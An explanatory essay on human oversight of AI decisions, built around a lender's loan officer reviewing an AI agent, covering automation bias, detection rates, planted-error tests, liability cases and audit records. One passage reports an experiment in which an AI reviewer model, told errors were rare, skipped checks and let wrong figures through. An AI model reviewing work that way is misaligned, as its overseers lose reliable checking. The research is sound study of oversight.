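The strongest evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Reading with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, so the extra detections did not come with more missed cancers. The trial did not measure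 deaths or overdiagnosis.

MASAI shows that AI can help radiologists find cancer, but it did not test how often they catch the AI's mistakes. Smaller experiments did, and their results were much worse. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right and 45.5% when they were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. In another experiment, ten British readers found a median of 71% of the cancers an AI system had missed when they could not see its prompts, and 39% when they could.

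Both experiments included far more AI errors than a clinic would normally see, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Their results are compatible with MASAI, because an AI system can improve results overall while making its users perform worse on the few cases it gets wrong. Sánchez suggests that this kind of help works best when it points to a specific place in an image, because a radiologist can check that place quickly. A written diagnosis takes almost as much work to check as to make. The same would apply to an agent's recommendation to refuse a loan, unless the recommendation links to the record it is based on.

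A September 2026 experiment measured both the benefit of AI help and over-reliance on it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors carry out 260 consultations with simulated patients. The doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI help and 62.3% without it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time when they could see it, and 38.8% of the time even when they could not.

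The 38.8% figure shows that a person can agree with a wrong AI system without having relied on it, because both tend to err on hard cases. The 17-point difference may reflect over-reliance, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The unaided doctors had no reference sources, which made the AI's help look more valuable than it might in a real clinic. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

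Comparisons across many fields are also mixed. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone in 85% of studies, but on average they did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, especially in decision-making tasks.

### How much checking is sensible

Some missed errors come from a reasonable decision to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to minimise the total time lost, including the time that missed errors cost later. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

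s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present. If a missed error costs c minutes and a repair costs R minutes, checking is worthwhile only when the AI's error rate q is above

q† = κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold error rate q† is about 0.85%. When the AI system's error rate q is above this threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†). If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes and will catch roughly 92% of the errors. If the error rate falls to 2%, the worker should check for about 4 minutes and will catch only 58%. In both cases about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking, so the better system saves time without making the finished work more accurate.

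A falling detection rate may therefore be sensible if the reviewer knows the true error rate. A reviewer who thinks the system is ten times more reliable than it is will let through up to ten times as many errors. Like L in the cost test, c should include the applicant's losses.

Lijo tested part of this in October 2026, using AI models instead of people as reviewers. One model drafted business briefs, each with nine figures from company accounts, and another checked them. When 30% of the drafts contained a planted error and the reviewer was told that rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made no checks in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

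The experiment provides little evidence about loan officers, but it matters to a lender considering using one AI system to check another. A study of consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyses, offers a parallel among people. They chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had the model and a short introduction to using it finished in 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 minutes for those without it, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without it.

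### Disagreement that does not correct errors

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found this in an experiment on hiring and lending, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues.

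The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. They used the results to train AI models that predicted how well each "applicant" would perform. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of applicants and received a small payment that depended on how well someone they had chosen performed. A third of the professionals had no AI help. Another third had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

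The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair model, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic one. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Even when a model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. They rejected much of the advice, but often in favour of applicants who suited their own preferences, so their disagreement did not remove the discrimination. In interviews, 13 participants described putting their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. The applicants and stakes were artificial, but bankers who received an explicit warning about bias should have found it easier to resist bias than officers who receive none.

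In practice, employers can also focus human review on the wrong candidates. The ICO examined how employers use automated recruitment tools and reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that most believed their hiring managers made the decisions and the software only supported them. However, it frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager reads the "green" candidates' answers, looks at some of the "amber" ones and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

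Under this arrangement, the manager is very unlikely to notice a good candidate whom the software wrongly marks red. She might still reject several green candidates after careful reading, which would make her look like an independent reviewer. A lender would miss wrongful refusals in the same way if its officers studied recommended approvals, where its money is at risk, but skimmed recommended refusals.

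### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, is a tempting measure of whether review works because software can count overrides automatically. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 files in which the agent has made 30 wrong recommendations. Each overrides 20 of them.

| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Files overridden | 20 | 20 |
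| Wrong recommendations caught | 12 | 2 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 8 | 18 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 40% | 6.7% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 26 | 46 |

The lender's dashboard would show two identical officers. But without any review there would have been 30 wrong decisions, so the first officer prevents a few and the second adds 16. In the symbols of the cost test for review, the override rate is

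p × d + (1 − p) × r

where p is the AI's error rate, d is the detection rate and r is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. Any single override rate fits many combinations of the three. If the vendor improves the model, the override rate may fall while the officers work exactly as before. A manager who sets a target for overrides can make the problem worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to overturn a few borderline files at random.

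A very low override rate is still a reason to investigate. VioGén is a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the recommendations were right.

### Planted errors

The lender can calculate the first officer's 40% only if it knows there were 30 errors, and normally it doesn't. It could pay a second team to recheck a random sample against the original records, but with a 3% error rate the team would have to recheck about 1,000 files to find 30 errors. It is cheaper for the lender to plant errors by taking 30 files it knows are correct, changing one thing in each summary, and counting how many of the changes its officers notice.

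Airport security already does this with software called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS values this as training as well as measurement because it keeps people alert when real threats are rare. Loan officers could benefit even more, because they otherwise get almost no feedback on the applications they refuse. The professionals in the European experiment also complained that they never found out whether their decisions were right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

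Thirty planted errors give only a rough estimate of an officer's detection rate. If she catches 12, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. That is enough to distinguish her from a colleague who catches 2, but not to rank a whole team.

The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of figures copied from the wrong company, which left a duplicate in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of error. More seriously, the lender can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Nobody had considered that the agent might drop the word "possible" when describing a possible default, so nobody would have tested for it before the first complaint. Mistakes found through complaints and audits are therefore the best source of new tests.

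Officers may also behave differently if they expect tests. If one file in ten contains a planted error, they will probably search harder than they would at the normal rate, and the test will overstate how many errors they usually catch. The lender should keep planted errors rare, and the loan system must stop test files before they trigger letters to real applicants. The lender should also use the results to improve how the review job is set up rather than to punish officers, because officers who fear punishment for each miss have a reason to reject anything unusual.

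### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

In a 2022 article, the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued from similar evidence that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, and both the agency and the vendor avoid harder questions about whether the agency should use it at all.

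Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would be able to review both. Walter (2023) takes a similar position on the EU's AI Act in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW. He argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it.

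The EDPS gives an example that supports Green. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. Its makers released it before it was ready, partly because they assumed doctors would catch its mistakes, but many doctors didn't have the time to challenge it or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

Human oversight could still be worthwhile when reviewers catch few errors, because it has other purposes. *Better together* identifies three purposes in the literature: correcting errors and bias, making a person accountable because an AI system has no legal liability, and bringing empathy and individual circumstances into the decision. A loan officer who catches few errors might still listen to an applicant whose income fell because of an illness. This is a good argument for giving applicants someone to talk to, but a weaker one for having an officer sign files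 without meeting anyone. Naming that officer as accountable for errors she could not see would be the kind of cover Green objects to.

Another reply is that Green demands too much, since the alternative to a flawed AI system with weak review is often an official working alone, who also makes mistakes and has biases. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people usually do better with AI than without it supports this. Green could accept this and still insist that an agency justify the system by its own measured performance, without assuming any benefit from a reviewer whose effect nobody has tested.

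Green seems right about the burden of proof, but that doesn't mean lawmakers should drop oversight requirements before they have something to replace them. An applicant is no better off with a lender that has a bad model and no reviewer than with one that has a bad model and a poor reviewer. A requirement to publish detection rates would meet much of his objection. Laux, whose proposals the EDPS summarises, similarly recommends that organisations justify each system in a detailed report and disclose the results of tests on their human oversight.

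### What might raise the detection rate

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have the officer judge the file before she sees the agent's recommendation. The EDPS notes that some radiologists already work this way and that it can reduce the bias. It also helps preserve her skill, because she keeps practising on the original records. The lender can compare her first and final answers to see how often the recommendation changed her decision and whether the change was correct. But the lender saves little time if she does the whole job herself, so this probably suits a sample of files and those with an adverse record. It also does nothing about her own prejudices, which the European experiment found in professionals who had no AI help.

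Reducing caseloads addresses fatigue but may help less than managers hope. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session, so rest alone would not have made them good reviewers. The EDPS describes a Polish employment service whose advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers. The advisers had too much work, but extra time would have solved only part of the problem, because they also had poor guidance on when to override the algorithm and some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

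Asking for fewer but larger approvals looks more promising. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that people engage more with a decision they can understand as a whole. However, many of those rejections may reflect taste, and Anthropic doesn't report how often users catch dangerous plans.

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out social science research, either with no human involvement or with a researcher who had to approve the question, the method and publication. The second version also used fixed, repeatable code for data processing and statistics. Serious failures occurred in 72% of runs in the first version and 16% in the second.

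A smaller experiment separated the effects of the approvals and the fixed code. Adding the approvals reduced failures from 35% to 20% with the fixed code and from 70% to 45% without it. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the drop from 35% to 20% is a difference of three runs. Zhu and colleagues also counted a run as a success if a researcher refused to publish flawed work. This is a fair measure of whether bad results are published, but it does not show that the approvals produced more good research.

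The lender could likewise use ordinary code for anything it can state as a rule. A short program can compare the agent's summary with the bureau's report and stop the file if a word such as "possible" has disappeared. It will work as reliably on the eightieth file as on the first. Officers could then spend their time on ambiguous cases, where the Berlin research institute HIIG considers human judgement most important in credit lending.

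An automated check also needs a person or system to act on its warnings. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the study covered only failed runs, it cannot show how often such warnings succeed. It suggests, though, that a warning should stop the loan file, because a note in a long log is easy to ignore.

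In May 2026 the EDPS brought many of these measures together in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It suggests that EU institutions track the error detection rate and how often staff override the system. It also lists a maximum workload per shift, planted anomalies, regular tests of staff without the system's help, and rotation between tasks to prevent habit. The EDPS also recommends auditing a sample of both positive and negative decisions, which would expose managers who never read the red candidates' answers.

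The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment and sets no minimum scores. An institution could tick the box for measuring how many errors its staff catch even if they catch 7%. However, the checklist addresses part of Green's objection. The EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is not ready for use, and that its owners should fix it first.

For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS also recommends that more than one person check independently. If two officers each catch 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 64%. But if they miss the same errors, the second officer catches nothing more. Two officers who read the same summary, with the word "possible" missing, would both have signed the woman's refusal. The second officer therefore needs to start from the bureau's report.

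## Who answers for over-reliance on AI

Suppose the lender raises each officer's daily target from 80 files to 400. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, that leaves 72 seconds for each file. The agent recommends refusing an applicant, but its summary shows two different dates of birth, which suggests it has mixed up two people. The officer signs anyway. When the applicant complains, the lender replies that its officer should have noticed.

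The lender has a point, because the clue was on the page, but three parties besides the officer could also have prevented the mistake.

| Party | Part in the mistake | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| User: the loan officer | Signed without comparing the dates | Sending the file back |
| Manager who set the caseload | Chose a target that left 72 seconds a file | A lower target, or extra time for files with conflicting records |
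| Owner: the head of consumer lending | Approved the agent without finding out whether officers could check its work at that pace | A trial day with planted errors |
| Provider: the vendor, or the lender for anything its own engineers built | Promised more accuracy than the system delivers, or made the recommendation prominent and the conflict hard to see | Honest error rates and a visible warning |

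Two people can each be fully at fault for one mistake, whereas compensation is a fixed sum, so when one party pays more, another pays less. The manager's bad target does not by itself excuse the officer's inattention, but evidence that she could not reasonably have caught the error does reduce her blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Cars have crumple zones, parts that collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person who works with a complex automated system can similarly end up protecting the system's reputation, by taking the blame for failures she had limited control over.

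One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, and the tank they used as a guide stayed full. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that clogged that morning. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

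In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. Airbus had already started replacing the sensors on that model, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots.

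Elish points out that when regulators certify autopilots, they count one as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can have failed by that standard. The lender would create the same arrangement if its policy called the agent "decision support" and the officer the decision-maker. Every wrong refusal would then be an officer's error by definition, whatever her caseload.

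By Elish's own account, the Air France pilots should have had enough time and knowledge to recover from the stall, so she does not clear the operators of all fault. She studied blame in the press and official reports, not legal liability, and a few well-known accidents cannot show how often the pattern occurs. The pattern did not occur with the Therac-25 radiation machine. The technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the overdoses became widely known, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

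### What the officer could do in 72 seconds

A 300-word summary takes 72 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, so an officer who reads all 400 properly spends eight hours on them and has no time for anything else. If opening the credit bureau's report and comparing it with the summary takes four more minutes per file, checking all 400 files would take almost another 27 hours.

She does have some choice about which files to check closely. If she spent only 30 seconds on most files, she could spend five minutes on about 62 of them. We can reasonably expect her to choose files with an obvious conflict, so she bears some of the blame for signing the one with two dates of birth. She bears little or none for the earlier refusal, in which the agent had dropped the word "possible", because nothing in the summary gave her a reason to pick that file.

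Lee and colleagues distinguish between workplaces where AI is an "assistant" to a worker who makes the decision and workplaces where it is an "arbiter", which makes the decision and leaves the worker to explain it. The lender's policy describes the agent as an assistant, but at 400 files a day it is an arbiter for most applicants. If the lender disciplines only the officer, she becomes a moral crumple zone. The lender would also learn nothing useful, because her replacement would have the same 72 seconds per file.

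### Professionals who had time to check

The case for holding the user responsible is much stronger when a professional had time to check and a duty to do so. Lawyers who cite court cases that do not exist are the clearest example, and the leading English ruling on them is the High Court's decision in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A barrister cited five non-existent cases in a claim against a London council over temporary housing. One carried the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. When the council asked for copies, the barrister drafted a reply dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors", and her client's law centre sent it.

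A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The High Court then used the case to state a general duty. Lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources, just as they would have to answer for a trainee's work. The court said that a lack of textbooks or subscriptions would be only marginal mitigation, because the barrister could have searched the National Archives' website or visited a law library.

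It is unclear whether *Ayinde* involved over-reliance on AI, because the barrister denied using AI to prepare the claim and the court never established where the citations came from. In the court's view, she had either deliberately cited invented cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court, but the judges decided not to begin contempt proceedings, partly because they could not easily resolve the disputed facts in that kind of hearing.

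Even here, the court looked beyond the person who wrote the document. The law centre paid as much as the barrister because it had not routinely checked the authorities that barristers cited. The court cleared the paralegal who had sent the email, because she had referred every question to the barrister or her supervising solicitor and had followed the solicitor's instructions. The barrister, still in training at the time, said that nobody had checked her written work, which her chambers disputed. The judges told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures against the misuse of AI, and warned that in future cases they could be asked whether they had done so.

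Such cases have become common. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI system had invented. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the AI company Vaquill. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for invented material.

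Penalties have grown severe in some courts. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) quotes an expert who considers the $31,150 the highest such figure in Canada. A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. On 24 November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, which Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) shows were extensive. The suspension is therefore a poor guide to the penalty for a failure to check alone.

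A Delaware case bears more directly on how to divide blame. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief, but sanctioned only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

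These rulings rarely mention providers, although providers' products can encourage trust. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialist legal research tools invented material 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. A lawyer misled by a product sold for legal research has a better complaint against its provider than one misled by a general chatbot. She still has to look up any case the product cites, because that takes only a few minutes and she knows the court will rely on the case.

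In its dispute with the Australian government, Deloitte answered as a firm for unchecked work. In 2025 it agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report on a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report cited nonexistent academic works and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the errors, and Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used generative AI. The firm had the expertise and could have checked the references before delivery, so it could hardly blame the software. The public could not tell from the refund who had skipped the check or whether the firm had allowed that person enough time for it.

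### When the organisation leaves no time

Former employees of the American health insurer Cigna described a review process that made checking nearly impossible. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported that the company's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a single month, which would have taken about 20 hours at that average. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said, and former employees said that the doctors did not see patients' records.

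Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure a patient received with the diagnosis on the claim. It is simpler than the lender's agent but raises the same question about the signature. The loan officer has 72 seconds, 60 times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly had.

Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says PxDx speeds up approvals and sends doctors only claims that lack a diagnosis Cigna's coverage policies require. It says the doctors then look at the procedure, diagnosis and policy, and approve the denial if they agree. Cigna adds that they can reverse a denial on appeal if someone supplies evidence of medical need.

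If matching codes is enough to decide these claims, a quick review may be harmless, but then the doctor's signature adds nothing and patients should know that the decision came from a rule. If the claims need medical judgement, nobody can exercise it in 1.2 seconds without the patient's records. Either way, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed the process. The patients who sued Cigna took a similar view.

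No court has decided whether the process was lawful. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' claim for denied benefits but allowed two others to continue, one for breach of Cigna's duties under the federal law on employee benefit plans and one under California's unfair competition law. The two remaining named plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way, and the judge must first decide whether they can. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed on 24 August, proposes that the plaintiffs file their arguments on that question by 29 October 2026 and that the last reply be due on 15 March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

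### How mock jurors assign blame

Employees have to worry about how a jury, a manager or a newspaper reader will judge them. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, a team led by Brown University researchers asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in an invented malpractice case, in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Each participant read one of five versions, which varied whether an AI system had also examined the scan, whether its answer matched the radiologist's, and whether the jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes.

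AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article from a company that sells such software, reports that 72.9% of jurors judged against a radiologist who missed an abnormality the AI had flagged. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Jurors were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

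Hindsight probably explains part of this. The jurors knew that the AI had been right, whereas the radiologist had to decide whether its warning was a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors judged her less severely when they saw the AI's error rates. That is sensible, because ignoring a warning is less careless when the system often raises false alarms.

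A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 participants an invented case from the team's earlier work. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when she reviewed it twice, although she made the same mistake in both versions. The researchers did not explore why, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). Jurors may see a second review as evidence of independent judgement. If so, a hospital could reduce its legal risk by adding a second review even if it caught no more errors.

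These experiments support part of Elish's argument, since how much participants blamed the radiologist depended on facts about the AI that did not change the mistake. But participants read short written cases and judged only the radiologist, so the results cannot show how people would divide blame among her, the hospital that set her workload and the company that supplied the AI.

### The pressure to agree with the AI

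If people blame a reviewer more for disagreeing with the AI than for agreeing with it, she has a reason to agree even when she thinks it is wrong. A short calculation shows how strong that reason can become. Let p be the chance, in the officer's own judgement, that the agent's recommendation is wrong. Let F be the penalty she expects for following a wrong recommendation, and O the penalty for overruling a correct one. An officer who cares only about avoiding penalties will overrule the agent when

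p > O / (O + F)

If mistaken overrides and mistaken agreements carry equal penalties, a loan officer who cares only about avoiding penalties will overrule an AI agent whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a mistaken override is four times as large, she will overrule the agent only when she is more than 80% sure it is wrong, so she would sign a refusal that she thought had a 70% chance of being wrong. Most officers also care about applicants, so the effect will usually be weaker, but a lender can create it unintentionally by investigating every override that goes wrong and no agreements.

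The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth allege that the company deliberately enforced reliance on an algorithm called nH Predict by disciplining staff who departed from its predictions. Nobody has proved this in court. The case began in November 2023 and has survived a major challenge, and the company has had to hand over internal information, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

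To keep the two penalties equal, the lender should judge officers by what they knew and did at the time, not by who turned out to be right. An officer who overruled the agent because two dates of birth conflicted made a good decision, even if the conflict later proved to be a typing error. The lender should also investigate a sample of the cases where officers agreed with the agent as carefully as it investigates overrides.

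### A test based on what the reviewer could do

A fair division of blame starts with what the reviewer was able to do. She bears most of the responsibility if she had enough time to check, could see the information that would have revealed the error, had been trained to recognise it, and could refuse to sign without suffering for it.

For each "no", responsibility moves to whoever could have changed the answer. The manager who set the caseload is responsible for the lack of time. Whoever designed the summary, possibly the provider, is responsible for the missing information. The owner is responsible for the lack of training because she approved the use without it. Anyone who punished earlier refusals is responsible for the lack of power to refuse.

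| Condition | Barrister in *Ayinde* | Cigna's doctors, as reported | Loan officer with 400 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to look up five cases | 1.2 seconds on average | 72 seconds |
| Information | Public records of court judgments | No patient records | The summary, but rarely the bureau's report |
| Training | Still a trainee, with her supervision in dispute | Qualified doctors | None on how the agent shortens records |
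| Power to refuse | Could leave out any case she had not found | Could disagree, according to Cigna | Can reject a recommendation but not the target |
| Where most responsibility falls | The barrister, with a share for the law centre and possibly her supervisors | Those who designed the process | The manager and the owner, except for errors visible in the summary |

The test has to apply to each error, not to the job as a whole. On the same day, the same officer can be at fault for missing two dates of birth but not for missing a word that the agent had removed. She is also at fault if she signs a statement that she checked a file when she knows she did not, even though the lender set an impossible target.

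Critics could object that the test lets careless reviewers escape blame, because almost everyone at work is short of time and could blame a manager. Removing the blame might also remove a reason to be careful. *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence* (Jauhiainen, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reviews earlier research, concludes that holding overseers accountable makes their oversight more effective by improving how they gather and process information.

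The objection is right that accountability can improve checking, but only if the reviewer can act on it. Accepting responsibility may not be enough either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which people generally said they accepted responsibility when using a self-driving car. But those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over, and their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to do so. Although the study covered driving, it gives the lender a reason not to rely on reminding officers that they are responsible for what they sign.

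The test also protects a careless officer less than the objection suggests, because the lender can check her excuse against its records. Suppose she signs most files in nine seconds when she has 72, or misses nearly all the planted errors that are visible in the summary while colleagues with the same target catch most of them. The target doesn't explain either failure, and she should answer for it. The manager should still answer for the target, because even the most careful officers cannot meet it and open the bureau's report for every file.

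## Tracing a failure back to people

To judge the loan officer by what she could have done, someone has to find out what was on her screen, how long she had and what the agent gave her. Suppose the refused applicant complains to an ombudsman eight months later. By then the vendor has updated the scoring model twice, the engineers have rewritten the agent's instructions, and the officer has signed thousands of other files and doesn't remember this one. The ombudsman's investigator therefore has to rely on records the lender made at the time.

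### The records behind one refusal

She needs seven kinds of record, and each gap would leave her with a different wrong or incomplete story.

| Record | What the investigator can establish | What she would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Which scoring model, agent instructions and lending policy applied that day | She could rerun the file only on the current system, which may no longer make the mistake |
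| Inputs | The credit bureau's report exactly as it arrived | She might conclude that the bureau had reported a definite default |
| Output | The summary and score as the agent produced them | She could not tell whether the agent dropped the word "possible" or the officer's screen cut it off |
| Tool actions | Which records the agent requested and what came back | She could not tell whether the agent read the match status and left it out or never fetched it |
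| Permissions | What the agent and the officer could open or change, and who gave them that access | The lender could claim that the officer had been free to open the bureau's report |
| What the reviewer saw | The page on the officer's screen and how long she had it open | The lender could claim that she had the full file in front of her |
| Reason for approval | The evidence the officer relied on | An officer who believed the default was confirmed would look the same as one who never read the page |

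The investigator works backwards from the refusal letter. She compares the officer's screen with the agent's summary, and the summary with the bureau's report, until she finds the first difference. The word "possible" appears in the report but not in the summary, so the agent dropped it. She then restores the word and runs the saved scoring model again. If the applicant now passes the cut-off, the omission changed the outcome.

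She should also rerun the agent several times, because its output can vary. If it drops the word in nine runs out of ten, the instruction to fit everything on one page is probably the cause, and a simple test before launch would have exposed the problem. If it drops the word once in fifty runs, a careful tester could have missed the problem.

This locates the mistake but does not identify a person. To do that, she needs the history of the agent's instructions, including who wrote and approved each version, and the responsibility matrix as it stood on that date. In the lender's first matrix, nobody was assigned responsibility for what the summary kept. The next person to question is the head of consumer lending, who approved the agent while that responsibility was unassigned.

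A full list of events can still hide a mistake. In a simulation by Kurz and colleagues, two bank payments have identical transaction records. In each, the software has to settle an open question before paying. It can run a fast check, which takes two units of time and four of staff effort, or ask for clarification, which takes six units of time and one of effort. It asks for clarification both times. In the first case, the bank had told it to save effort. In the second, the bank had told it to save the customer's time, but the instruction was garbled before it reached the software. The amount, time of payment and outcome are the same in both cases, so to detect the mistake the bank has to record both the rule it authorised and the rule the software applied.

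Kurz and colleagues also want the record to include the available alternatives, when each change took effect, and when someone entered it. At the lender, a correction from the bureau might take effect on Monday but reach the file on Wednesday, so an officer who signed on Tuesday could not have known about it. In a test, the researchers recovered five specified facts about the outcome from each of 47 complete records. They did not test whether bank staff would keep such records or interpret them correctly.

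A lender can order its own engineers to keep all this, but it can't order other organisations to do the same. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. The lender would need a term in its contract to get the income company's logs. If its agent took a figure from an unknown agent online, the lender might have nobody to ask for logs.

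### Finding the agent and the step

When several agents work on one task, their logs can run to thousands of pages, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the mistake. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. For each run, people labelled the agent responsible and the "decisive" step, the one that would have avoided the failure if corrected. The best automatic method tested identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

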